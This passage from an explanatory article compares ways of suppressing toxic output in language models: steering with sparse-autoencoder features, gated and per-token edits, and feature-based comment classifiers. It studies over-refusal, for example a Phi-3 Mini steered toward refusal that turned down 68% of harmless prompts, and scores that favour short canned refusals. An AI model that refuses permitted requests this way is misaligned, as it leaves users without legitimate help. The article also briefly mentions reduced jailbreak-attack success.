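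The team also steered the version of Gemma that Google had trained to follow instructions, the kind of model a chatbot would normally run on. They used SAEs from the original version. Without steering, the instruction-trained model scored 0.31. Constant steering lowered the score by between 0.03 and 0.13 at layer 10 and by between 0.06 and 0.19 at layer 20, depending on the strength.

### Fluency and general abilities

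A low toxicity score is only useful if the model still writes sensible text. Goyal and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, another language model, rate the fluency of 250 continuations per setting as 0, 1 or 2. Under constant steering, GPT-2's fluency held up at a strength of 0.5, but nearly every continuation was incoherent at 1.5 and above, including at 2.0 and 2.5, where toxicity was near zero. Per-input and per-token steering kept GPT-2 much more fluent but removed less toxicity.

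Gemma stayed about as fluent as before under every setting except per-input steering at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5, which produced noticeably more incoherent text. The judge was told to ignore relevance and coherence with the wider context, so a fluent continuation unrelated to the prompt could still get the top score.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma may tolerate steering better because it is larger or because its SAEs use a different activation function. The same strength may also disturb one model more than the other, because strength is relative to the feature's maximum activation, not to the length of the hidden state. Subtracting a vector of length 60 changes a hidden state of length 100 much more than one of length 1,000. Matching the size of the disturbance in both models would help to separate these explanations.

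The team also tested the models' general abilities on seven standard benchmarks, including science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense sentence completion. Even constant steering at a strength of 2.5 had little effect on scores. The largest drops were about 6% for GPT-2 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and about 2% for Gemma on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

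GPT-2 thus kept its benchmark scores at a steering strength that ruined its writing. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the steered model still has its knowledge but struggles to find suitable replacement words. The test format may also explain the result, because these benchmarks usually compare the probabilities that a model gives to a few fixed answers and don't require it to write a sentence. If steering lowers all of those probabilities by similar amounts, the same answer still ranks highest. GPT-2 Small is also a weak model, so its scores on the harder tests probably had little room to fall.

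### When one feature splits into several

A larger SAE dictionary can divide one broad feature into several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Goyal and colleagues cite a feature for words starting with L, which split into one for lowercase and one for uppercase. A feature for insults could similarly split into features for particular slurs, and subtracting one would leave the others in place.

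They measured the effect by steering Gemma with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. With the best single feature from each, toxicity was 0.062 higher on average with the larger dictionary. They then added up the directions of all the toxic features found in the larger dictionary, multiplied the sum by the average of the features' α values, and subtracted the result. This cut the gap to 0.01 without harming fluency.

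Summing the features may help because it recombines the divided concept, but it also changes the hidden state more. If three features have perpendicular directions and an average α of 50, subtracting 50 along each of them moves the hidden state by 50 × √3, or about 87. Steering with one of them would move it by only about 50. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger change. An engineer could check this by moving the hidden state the same total distance along a single feature.

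### Profanity scores and group hatred

All these results are about English profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks. Goyal and colleagues state that their definition leaves out hateful and extremist language, as well as toxicity in languages with little training data. A model that stopped producing swear words but still produced text expressing contempt for a group could therefore get a good score.

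The team compared Detoxify's scores with Perspective API's on the output from one ablation setting and found a correlation of 0.91. This makes it unlikely that the results depend on a quirk of Detoxify, but it doesn't show that either scorer would flag a polite sentence about keeping a group out of town.

People may also see less improvement than the scores suggest. Han and colleagues tested LM-Steer on GPT-2 with 10,000 harmless prompts and 25 continuations for each. The average of the highest Perspective score for each prompt fell from 0.53 to between 0.22 and 0.30, depending on the model's size. When four students compared continuations from LM-Steer and plain GPT-2, they judged LM-Steer's less toxic in 24.5% of cases and GPT-2's less toxic in 19%, and saw no difference in the rest. Part of the reason is probably that the score is based on the worst of 25 continuations, while most individual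 continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless even without LM-Steer. Users also see individual replies, so the students' judgments may be closer to what users would experience.

Both models in the SAE experiments are also far smaller than those behind current commercial chatbots. Gemma's results were better than GPT-2's, but two models are too few to show that results improve with model size.

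### A study in which general performance fell

O'Brien and colleagues got a much less reassuring result on general abilities when they tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE on the model's sixth layer, asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail, and looked for features that were active during its refusal. Holding one of these features, number 22373, at a high activation made the model refuse more often.

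At a value of 12, the share of harmful prompts that the model refused rose from 58% to 96% on WildGuard, a test set that includes disguised requests. The share of harmless prompts that it refused rose from 6% to 68%. Its benchmark scores fell too:

| Feature 22373 | MMLU (general knowledge) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
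| Held at 10 | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Held at 12 | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

The model answered more benchmark questions incorrectly, and on MMLU it developed a strong bias toward answer C. The team found no refusals among its answers, so refusals do not explain the errors. A milder version of the experiment lowered Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score from 79% to 61%.

The damage seems to come at least partly from the method of steering. To test whether it arose because refusal is closely connected to everything else a chat model does, O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious link to safety. On some benchmarks, performance fell at least as much as it had with the refusal feature. One answer from the steered model included the claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

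The two studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters. The direction of the change is a likely candidate. O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a feature, which gives every token a strong signal that normally appears in only a few places, and later layers may act on it. Goyal and colleagues subtracted a feature, and later layers may have learned less about how to process a strongly negative value. Weng and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since strengthening a profanity feature also lowered the model's MMLU score. But subtraction can also do serious damage, as it did when it made GPT-2's output incoherent.

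The amount of steering also matters. When O'Brien and colleagues held two refusal features at 4, the success rate of one kind of automated attack fell from 54% to 13%, while the MMLU score fell by only three points and the mathematics score rose by two. Their main experiments may have used much stronger steering, relative to the length of the hidden state, than Gemma received.

The choice of benchmarks could explain some of the rest. GSM8K requires a model to write out a solution in several steps, so one bad word can spoil the answer, and none of the seven tests for GPT-2 and Gemma required this. However, Phi-3 Mini also did badly on MMLU, which is multiple choice. Phi-3 Mini's scores also started high, so they had further to fall, and a change at its sixth layer passes through most of the model before it reaches the output.

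A direct test would strengthen and weaken the same feature in the same model, by the same amount, and run both sets of benchmarks. Until someone does this, the stable scores for GPT-2 and Gemma are weak evidence that a hate filter would leave a chatbot's other abilities intact.

### Weakening whole layers

One newer method, described in *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026), looks for the layers that respond most to toxic text instead of a single feature. Beniwal and Singh ran toxic and neutral prompts through five models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and averaged each layer's activations separately for the two sets. They scored each layer by subtracting one average from the other and adding up the sizes of the differences. In one version of the method, they multiplied the output of the highest-scoring layers by a number below 1 while the model was writing. This weakens everything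 those layers contribute, not only the toxic part.

In another version, Beniwal and Singh located the layers with a related measure and permanently edited those layers' weights. The edit subtracts the difference between the toxic and neutral averages, in proportion to how closely an input resembles the average toxic input. They argue that the edit doesn't change neutral inputs, because these are perpendicular to the toxic average. This seems doubtful, because toxic and neutral English sentences share most of their grammar and vocabulary, so their averages probably point in similar directions.

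The highest-scoring layers were near the start in TinyLlama and near the end in Llama 3.2 3B, so an engineer would have to repeat the search for each new model.

The best reduction came from editing ten feed-forward layers in TinyLlama. The share of its output that PolyGuard, an automatic safety classifier, labeled unsafe fell from 44.6% to 29.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 17.6 to 19.5. Stronger edits severely damaged the output. In Llama 3.2 3B, the unsafe share fell from 39.8% to zero, but perplexity rose from 22 to 9,297. Beniwal and Singh attribute the perfect safety score to incoherent output. In Gemma, an equally strong edit also ruined the text but raised the unsafe share by 21 percentage points, so classifiers don't always label nonsense as safe.

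Beniwal and Singh's results also depend heavily on the classifier. PolyGuard and Llama Guard, a similar tool from Meta, differed by 25 to 40 percentage points on the same unedited output. After edits to the attention layers, scores improved on Llama Guard but worsened on PolyGuard. Beniwal and Singh think PolyGuard also penalises refusals and evasive answers. They did not test any competing detoxification method, so it is unclear whether weakening layers works better than subtracting a feature.

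### Detoxification without a learned feature

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, avoid searching the model's internals altogether. Their method, TIDE, changes the embeddings of the prompt, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. The model writes a continuation and Perspective API scores it. If the score is 0.5 or higher, the program makes several copies of the embeddings, adds a little random noise to each copy, and has the model write and score a continuation from each one. It then estimates which way toxicity rises:

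g = average of [(score with noise − original score) / μ] × noise

Here μ is the size of the noise. The estimate g adds noise that raised the score and subtracts noise that lowered it. The program moves the embeddings a small step in the direction opposite to g and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.5. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the same words.

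Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on the same 1,199 prompts, but used a larger model, GPT-2 Large, and generated three continuations per prompt, again of 20 tokens each. They compared TIDE with methods that use learned components. DeStein and Toxification Reversal steer hidden states along a direction found by contrasting toxic and harmless behaviour. RAD uses a trained scoring model to adjust the probability of each next word. In the table, the toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5.

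| Method | Mean toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.495 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.271 | 32.1% | 6.63 |
| DeStein | 0.087 | 6.2% | 8.72 |
| RAD (mildest setting) | 0.157 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| TIDE | 0.122 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

DeStein had the lowest mean toxicity but the least fluent text. Constant steering in GPT-2 showed the same tradeoff, although the numbers can't be compared directly because the models and scorers differ. TIDE's mean toxicity was nearly as low, and its text was much more fluent.

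TIDE's toxic rate is less impressive than it looks, because the program keeps trying until its output passes Perspective, the same scorer used to measure that rate. Saglam and Kalogerias repeated the evaluation with a different scorer, Detoxify, and found that TIDE still had lower toxicity than the other methods at similar fluency, which suggests that its low rate isn't just due to Perspective's mistakes. TIDE is also slow, taking up to about 9 seconds compared with about 1 for RAD.

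TIDE can only remove what its scorer detects. If the model writes "Families like the [group] lower the tone" and the scorer rates it at 0.2, the program stops there and the user sees the sentence.

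## Intervening only when the feature becomes active

Most of what a chatbot writes contains no hate, so constant steering mainly edits text that didn't need it. If 2 of the 200 tokens in a reply are hateful, the method changes the hidden state 198 times for no benefit. Those edits can also do harm. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* that adding even a fixed vector can produce hidden states unlike those that occurred in training, and that models are sensitive to such states.

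A gate avoids most edits by checking the feature at each token and changing the hidden state only if the feature's activation exceeds a threshold. Goyal and colleagues' per-token steering used a simple gate, which left GPT-2 more fluent but also more toxic than constant steering did. Later gates differ in how they detect toxicity and in how much of the hidden state they change.

### Detecting, editing and refusing

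*SEDATE*, from October 2026, describes a gate that needs no training. It relies on a set of neurons that respond mainly to aggressive text, which it selects with an entropy score like the one Lee and colleagues used. While the model writes, the program counts negative activations as zero and averages over the set. The result is the aggression signal:

a = (1/n) Σ max(0, zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and n is the number of neurons in the set. If four neurons have activations of 0.30, −0.20, 0.14 and 0.04, the signal is (0.30 + 0 + 0.14 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.12.

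To set the threshold, the engineer measures the signal on harmless text and takes the 99th percentile, so one harmless reading in a hundred still exceeds it. If the tokens of an ordinary reply behave like this calibration text, a harmless reply of 200 tokens will cause about two false alarms.

When the signal exceeds the threshold, the program multiplies the activation of every neuron in the set by (1 − γ) and adds βv to the residual stream, where v is a direction pointing towards non-aggressive text. One analysis of Mistral 7B used γ = 0.5 and β = 0.05. This value of γ halves the activations, so it would lower the signal in the example from 0.12 to 0.06. The size of βv does not depend on how far the signal is above the threshold.

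If the signal exceeds the threshold at several tokens in a row, the program abandons the reply and outputs a fixed refusal. If one token were enough, occasional false alarms would end many harmless replies.

### One reply, token by token

Suppose the chatbot is answering the question about the foreign family next door. The threshold is 0.10, and three alarms in a row trigger the refusal. All the numbers and words in this table are invented.

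| Latest token | Signal | Alarms in a row | Action | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.04 | 0 | none | mostly |
| mostly | 0.12 | 1 | damp and push | like |
| like | 0.11 | 2 | damp and push | people |
| people | 0.06 | 0 | none | anywhere |
| anywhere | 0.03 | 0 | none | else |

The reply reads "People from that country are mostly like people anywhere else". Without the edit at "mostly", the next token would have been "thieves". If the signal at "people" had been 0.13, the third alarm would have replaced the reply with the refusal. A chatbot that displays each token immediately would already have shown the user the start of the sentence.

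The example works only because the signal rises at "mostly", before the reply contains an insult. Neurons that responded only to insults would miss that step, as per-token steering probably did in GPT-2.

### Tests in seven languages

The main experiments covered English, Spanish, German, French, Italian, Chinese and Japanese. They used base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, plus the instruction-trained Aya Expanse 8B.

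The "aggressive" text came from TechHazardQA, a collection of hazardous technical questions. A question about making a poison need not express hostility towards anyone, so neurons selected using such questions may respond to dangerous requests, or even to chemistry, rather than to aggression. Four other datasets also consisted of harmful prompts, so the results concern harmful requests much more than hate.

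*SEDATE* compares the neurons selected in seven languages and concludes that a common core responds to aggression in all of them. Its text gives no overlap percentages, so the best evidence for this is indirect. With the same neurons, direction and threshold, the method also lowered harm scores in Arabic, Korean, Portuguese and Russian, which were not used in the selection. The benefit was uneven. In the base version of Llama, scores fell by 0.21 in Portuguese, about the average for the original seven languages, but by only 0.05 in Arabic.

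Some overlap would also be likely even without a shared representation of aggression. The texts were originally in English, so the versions in other languages presumably cover the same subjects. A neuron for explosives would then appear in every language, just as a neuron for aggression would.

*SEDATE* measures harm with the Beaver cost model, which automatically gives more harmful answers higher scores, and divides each score by the answer's length. On average, its method lowered this figure by 0.20 in the base models and 0.16 in the instruction-trained ones. The largest reduction was 0.52, for base Mistral in English. Safe prompting, which adds a request to answer responsibly, lowered the figure by only 0.03 for the same model and language.

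Dividing the total cost by length can favour short refusals. If a 20-token refusal and a 200-token safe answer both have a total cost of −10, the refusal scores −0.5 per token and the answer −0.05. The fixed refusal may therefore account for part of the improvement.

Llama Guard 3, which labels each complete answer safe or unsafe, avoids this problem. The share of English answers it labeled unsafe fell by 56 percentage points for base Mistral and by 51 for base Llama. Among the instruction-trained models, which are closer to what a chatbot would run on, the share fell by 26 to 40 points for Mistral, depending on the language. For Llama, it fell by only 1 to 3 points in every language except Japanese, where it fell by 15. Models that already refuse most harmful requests have less room to improve.

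People also compared 70 pairs of answers from base Llama, ten in each language. They judged the gated model's answer at least as safe as the safe-prompting answer in 76% of pairs, and at least as coherent in 66%. The safe-prompting answer was more coherent in the other 34%, including six of the ten Italian pairs, although *SEDATE* concludes that coherence is preserved.

### Harmless text that opens the gate

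On school mathematics, six of the seven models scored exactly the same with and without the gate, and the seventh lost 0.23 points. Reading comprehension was also almost unchanged, except in base Mistral, which had scored near chance to begin with. This is a better result than O'Brien and colleagues got when they held a refusal feature at a high value throughout. However, the identical scores probably mean that the detector hardly ever opened the gate on these tasks, so they don't show that the edit itself is harmless.

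News articles about violence or crime can activate the neurons and open the gate, even though summarising them is a harmless task. With the filter, the models' summaries scored lower on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary matches a reference. The score fell from 24.7 to 20.3 in the instruction-trained Llama and from 29.8 to 24.6 in Aya. The text of *SEDATE* mentions a drop of up to 7.6 points, but the largest in its table is 5.2. A chatbot with this filter might do badly at summarising a report of a racist attack.

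*SEDATE* describes the method's extra computing time as negligible but gives no timings. The claim is plausible, since reading and scaling a small set of neurons should take little time.

### Why the refusal is not a guarantee

*SEDATE* presents the fixed refusal as a guaranteed fallback whenever the edits fail, but this holds only if the detector detects the failure. If the model writes "Families like the [group] lower the tone, and a decent town would keep them out" and the signal stays at 0.05 throughout, the program makes no edits, counts no alarms and shows the user the whole sentence. A reply with readings such as 0.12, 0.08, 0.13 and 0.07 could also avoid the refusal, because the count returns to zero each time the signal drops below 0.10.

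Setting the threshold from harmless text controls false alarms but not misses, which depend on how far apart aggressive and harmless readings are. In the experiments, the difference between their averages ranged from about 0.04 to 0.10 and was largest in English. Suppose both kinds of readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. A threshold at the 99th percentile of harmless text is then about 0.07 above the harmless average. About 84% of aggressive readings exceed it if the averages differ by 0.10, but only about 16% do if they differ by 0.04. Two languages with the same false-alarm rate could therefore have very different miss rates.

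A fall in the signal after the edits is not strong evidence of success either, because the signal is the average of the neurons' activations, which the edits directly reduce. In base Mistral, the median signal on aggressive English inputs fell from about 0.135 to 0.045, but halving the activations would by itself have lowered it to about 0.068. The independent judges provide better evidence because they score the text the model wrote.

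### Varying the strength at each token

A fixed threshold treats a reading of 0.101 as an alarm and ignores a reading of 0.099. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the on-off decision with a sliding one. Their method, DSAS, uses a probe's score g, a number between 0 and 1, to mix the original hidden state x with the edited one, T(x):

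x′ = (1 − g)x + g T(x)

If the edit subtracts αv, this simplifies to x − gαv. The earlier toy probe scored the vermin comment 0.88 and the pest-control advertisement 0.04. Subtracting 3d from both would change the comment's reading from 3.0 to 0 and the advertisement's from 0.4 to −2.6. DSAS scales the subtraction by the probe's scores, so the comment's reading falls to 3.0 − 0.88 × 3 = 0.36, while the advertisement's falls only to 0.4 − 0.04 × 3 = 0.28.

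Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. With so few examples and thousands of numbers in each hidden state, a probe can easily separate the two sets using chance differences, so they first compressed the hidden states to five numbers. They also trained on the average hidden state of each sentence because nobody had marked which tokens were toxic.

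The probe learns from whole sentences but scores single tokens. A toxic sentence contains many harmless words, which pull its average towards that of harmless text. In Gemma 2 2B, toxic and harmless tokens were on average 2.84 times as far apart as toxic and harmless sentences. An edit calibrated on sentences is therefore too weak for the tokens that need it, and DSAS works better at a higher overall strength.

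On 600 new comments, half of them toxic, the probes were right 76% to 80% of the time. Their scores were well calibrated, so roughly 70% of comments scoring around 0.7 were toxic. In posts where people had marked the toxic passages, the probes scored a toxic token above a harmless one 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A sliding gate limits the damage from some of the probes' mistakes, because an uncertain score leads to only a partial edit.

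DSAS can be added to different steering methods. The methods tested included constant steering along the difference between two averages, and LinEAS, in which Rodríguez and colleagues multiply each number in the hidden state by a learned factor and add a learned constant. They train the edits at all layers together, so that each edit is fitted to the changes made in earlier layers. The comparison also included CAST, an on-off gate that steers the whole reply once triggered.

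The table gives the share of continuations that a toxicity classifier flagged, with perplexity on Wikipedia sentences in brackets. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues considered only settings that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered the MMLU score by at most 3%, and chose the one with the lowest toxicity.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
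| No steering | 18.5% (14.8) | 25.5% (13.7) | 29.4% (10.7) |
| CAST | 14.1% (14.8) | 11.5% (14.3) | 11.1% (11.1) |
| Constant steering | 4.5% (15.5) | 13.7% (14.3) | 14.2% (11.1) |
| Constant steering with DSAS | 3.5% (14.8) | 8.6% (14.2) | 9.8% (11.0) |
| LinEAS | 6.5% (14.8) | 9.8% (14.0) | 15.6% (11.0) |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 2.3% (15.5) | 4.0% (14.3) | 12.8% (11.1) |

DSAS improved both methods on all three models. CAST did badly on Gemma because its gate often failed to open, and even strong steering has no effect when the gate stays closed. Even with DSAS, 10% to 13% of the largest model's continuations were still toxic.

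Wikipedia sentences and MMLU questions are harmless, so a good gate stays nearly closed on them. These tests therefore measure how much damage the gate prevents, not the quality of the replies it edits. A demonstration that suppressed bananas instead of toxic content suggests that this quality can be poor. When the prompt was about a monkey that loved bananas, constant steering with the DSAS gate avoided the fruit but produced a muddled passage about numbers and a text file. On an unrelated fairy-tale prompt, the gated model continued the story sensibly, while constant steering without the gate turned it into a programming question.

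The gate makes the model slightly slower. When Qwen 2.5 7B wrote one reply at a time, its speed fell from 26.2 to 24.6 tokens per second, and constant steering alone accounted for 0.6 of that loss.

### Editing only part of the hidden state

DSAS varies the edit strength for each token but still applies the whole steering vector. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two gates that select which numbers in the hidden state to change.

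The separability gate is fixed in advance. For each position in the hidden state, it compares the values on toxic and harmless examples and estimates how often a random toxic example has a higher value than a random harmless one. A result near 50% means the position carries little information about toxicity, so the program never edits it. Fereidouni and colleagues keep a position only if its result is at least seven standard deviations from the 50% expected by chance. For toxicity, they used 5,000 examples of each kind, so a position must score below 46% or above 54%. Even a small difference is statistically reliable in a sample this large, so a position can pass the test and still be a weak detector.

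The posterior gate decides separately at each token whether to edit. It models the toxic and harmless values at each position as two bell curves and edits the position only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve. Suppose toxic values average 2 and harmless ones average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves cross at 1, so the gate edits a value of 1.4. It leaves a value of 0.3 alone because that value already looks harmless, and pushing it further would only disturb the model.

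To test the gates, Fereidouni and colleagues generated ten continuations for each of 500 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They chose the steering strength under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU, but measured MMLU performance by the probability given to the correct answer.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B: toxic | Perplexity | Qwen 3 1.7B: toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 16.06 | 6.42% | 13.43 |
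| DSAS | 3.52% | 15.76 | 4.06% | 13.80 |
| DSAS with separability gate | 2.06% | 16.34 | 3.18% | 14.01 |
| DSAS with posterior gate | 1.26% | 15.29 | 1.86% | 14.08 |
| DSAS with both gates | 0.48% | 16.54 | 2.32% | 14.07 |

For Gemma, the number of toxic continuations fell from 326 in 5,000 to 176 with DSAS and 24 with both gates added. Editing fewer numbers removed more toxicity, probably because selective edits do less damage, so the engineer can make them stronger before reaching the limits on perplexity and MMLU. On Qwen, the posterior gate did better without the separability gate, which may have excluded some useful positions.

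Fereidouni and colleagues chose the cutoff of seven standard deviations using the same Gemma experiment that gave the 0.48% result, which could have made that result look better than it should. The effect is probably small, because the other cutoffs they tried, from five to nine, gave between 0.40% and 0.70%.

The posterior gate also assumes that toxic and harmless text are equally common, which is unrealistic for most chatbots. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest assuming a lower share of toxic text where most conversations are harmless, but have not tested this. If the assumed share were 5%, the program would edit a value only if it were more than 19 times as likely under the toxic curve as under the harmless one. In the example, the cutoff would rise from 1 to about 2.5, which would leave nearly all harmless values unedited, but also about two thirds of the toxic ones.

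## Scoring comments by reading the features

A comment filter judges a finished comment as a whole, whereas a chatbot filter checks each token as the model generates it. The comment filter runs the text through a model, reads the hate feature at every token and pools the readings into a single score, which it compares with a threshold. Alternatively, it can pass the readings of many features to a small classifier. The model doesn't have to generate any text, so the filter can stop the computation at the layer where it reads the feature.

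### Combining the readings

The choice of pooling method can change the verdict. Here are two comments of four tokens each, with invented readings and the threshold of 2.0 from the earlier toy filter:

| Comment | Readings | Maximum | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Group] are vermin lol | 0.2, 0.1, 3.0, 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Holy shit great goal | 0.8, 1.9, 0.5, 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

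The maximum flags the hateful comment and passes the harmless one. The mean passes both, and a lower threshold wouldn't help, because the harmless comment has the higher mean.

The mean also falls as a comment gets longer. If the same four tokens appeared in a 40-token post and the other 36 tokens each had a reading of 0.1, the mean would drop to 0.19, while the maximum would still be 3.0. Anyone could get an insult past a filter that uses the mean by adding small talk. However, a single stray reading can push the maximum over the threshold, and the mean may work better for hostility that builds up over a whole sentence without any one strong word.

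Many researchers read the features only at the last token, because attention can carry information there from the whole comment. But attention may not carry information about the hateful part, and the last token itself may be an unrelated word such as "lol".

### Flagging a comment if any feature fires

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's public collection of SAEs for the Qwen models, includes a toxicity classifier with a very simple rule. The team took about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half toxic and half harmless. In each language, they used 4,000 texts to select features and kept 1,000 for testing.

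A feature "fires" on a text if its activation is above zero at any token. The team scored each feature by a difference:

Δ = share of toxic texts on which it fires − share of harmless texts on which it fires

A feature that fires on 70% of toxic texts and 4% of harmless ones scores 0.66. One that fires on 95% and 60% scores only 0.35, although it catches more toxic texts. The team kept the one, two, five or ten features with the highest scores at a layer and flagged a test text if any of them fired at any token. This is maximum pooling with a threshold of zero. Even with a threshold of zero, a feature must be among the 50 or 100 strongest at a token to fire, because these SAEs set all the others to zero.

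The best layer gave an F1 score above 0.90 on English in both models tested, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The earlier example filter, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%, has an F1 of 0.73. When half the texts are toxic, a filter that flags everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. A score of 0.90 is well above that, but precision would be lower on a forum where toxic comments are rare.

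The team chose the best layer by looking at the test scores, which makes the result too favourable, though probably only slightly. They also tried choosing the layer whose top feature had the largest Δ. This requires no test data and usually led to the best layer or one nearly as good. The method also needs few labelled texts. With a tenth of the selection data, it kept about 99% of its average F1 score across the languages.

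### Why longer texts cause more false alarms

An "any feature fires" rule gives a harmless comment many chances to fail. Suppose each feature fires by mistake on one harmless token in 10,000, and these mistakes are independent. With k features and n tokens, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(n × k)

which gives these false-alarm rates:

| Length of comment | 1 feature | 10 features | 50 features |
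|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 200 tokens | 2% | 18% | 63% |

Real mistakes are not independent. A word that wrongly activates one insult feature may well activate others, and an account of a violent crime could cause mistakes at a dozen tokens. When mistakes cluster, they affect fewer comments, so the real rates should rise more slowly than the table suggests. They can't fall, though, because under this rule an extra feature or an extra sentence at the end never removes a flag.

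Using more features catches more toxic comments but also causes more false alarms. In *Qwen-Scope*, going beyond a very small number of features brought little benefit. To limit false alarms on long posts, an operator could also raise the threshold above zero or require a feature to fire on at least two tokens.

### Letting a classifier weigh the features

Unlike the "any" rule, a small classifier can learn to treat some features as evidence against toxicity. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) added up each feature's activations over all the tokens of a text, then recorded 1 if the total was above 1 and 0 otherwise. They trained a logistic regression, the same formula as the earlier probe, on these ones and zeros.

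Suppose the classifier learns a weight of 3 for a slur feature, −2.5 for a feature that fires when someone objects to a remark, and a constant of −1. A comment with only the slur feature gets 3 − 1 = 2, which the formula converts to 0.88. A comment that quotes the slur to condemn it gets 3 − 2.5 − 1 = −0.5, or 0.38. The "any" rule would flag both if it included the slur feature.

Gallifant and colleagues applied public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B to texts in five languages from the same toxicity corpus the Qwen team used. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression directly on the hidden state of the last token. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for toxic and harmless texts.

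| Layer of Gemma 2 9B | SAE features | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| 20 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| 31 | 0.766 | 0.765 |

SAE features and hidden states performed nearly equally at layers 20 and 31, and hidden states did better at layer 9. In the instruction-trained version of the model, SAE features led by 0.014 at layer 20 and were slightly behind at the other two layers.

Gallifant and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SAE features do better than hidden states. When they varied the amount of training data, SAE features scored between 0.85 and 0.90 and hidden states between 0.80 and 0.85. But the comparison favours the SAE, because its classifier used every token and the hidden-state classifier used only the last. If SAE features only match hidden states even with this advantage, that is not a strong reason to use them.

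### Features found in English, comments in other languages

Gallifant and colleagues also trained classifiers on English and tested them on other languages. The table shows the F1 scores for Gemma 2 9B. The last column shows the overlap between the 20 most important features in each language and those in English, calculated as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

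| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.21 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.06 |

An overlap of 0.24 means about eight of the 20 features are the same, and 0.06 means about two. The English classifier did better where the overlap was larger, although four languages are a small sample. Its score of 0.592 on Chinese is close to what guessing would give if half the texts were toxic. Translating the texts into English made almost no difference to these scores.

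The Qwen team ran a similar test by selecting features on English texts and applying the "any" rule to texts in other languages. The features worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Qwen3-8B scored higher and more consistently across languages than Qwen3-1.7B, and its best layers were deeper. The toxic features of different languages overlapped most in the middle layers.

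*Qwen-Scope* attributes the differences to each language's distance from English. This fits Chinese and Amharic, but in Gallifant and colleagues' results German did much worse than Russian, although German is closer to English. The German texts may differ from the English ones in subject, or their labellers may have judged toxicity differently. An operator can't assume that a filter will work in a language just because the language resembles English. Feature selection seems to need only a few hundred labelled texts, so it makes sense to repeat it in each language.

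### SAE features against ordinary probes

Researchers disagree about whether SAE features detect concepts better than a probe on the raw hidden states. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) compared the two on prompts about biological weapons. The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

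With maximum pooling, the SAE features did as well as or slightly better than the hidden states on synthetic prompts. On prompts written by people, the hidden states did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet. The features had a clearer advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in unusual formats, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for the hidden states. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

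In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test. They collected 113 classification tasks, including hate speech, offensive language and toxic messages to chatbots, to find out what an SAE would add for an engineer who already had good tools. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, picked the one that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. They then repeated the process with SAE classifiers added to the choices. These used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

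An SAE classifier scored best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data, making one class rare or giving some examples the wrong label. They expected the SAE to help in these conditions, since its features are supposed to represent meaningful concepts, but on average it did not improve results in any of them.

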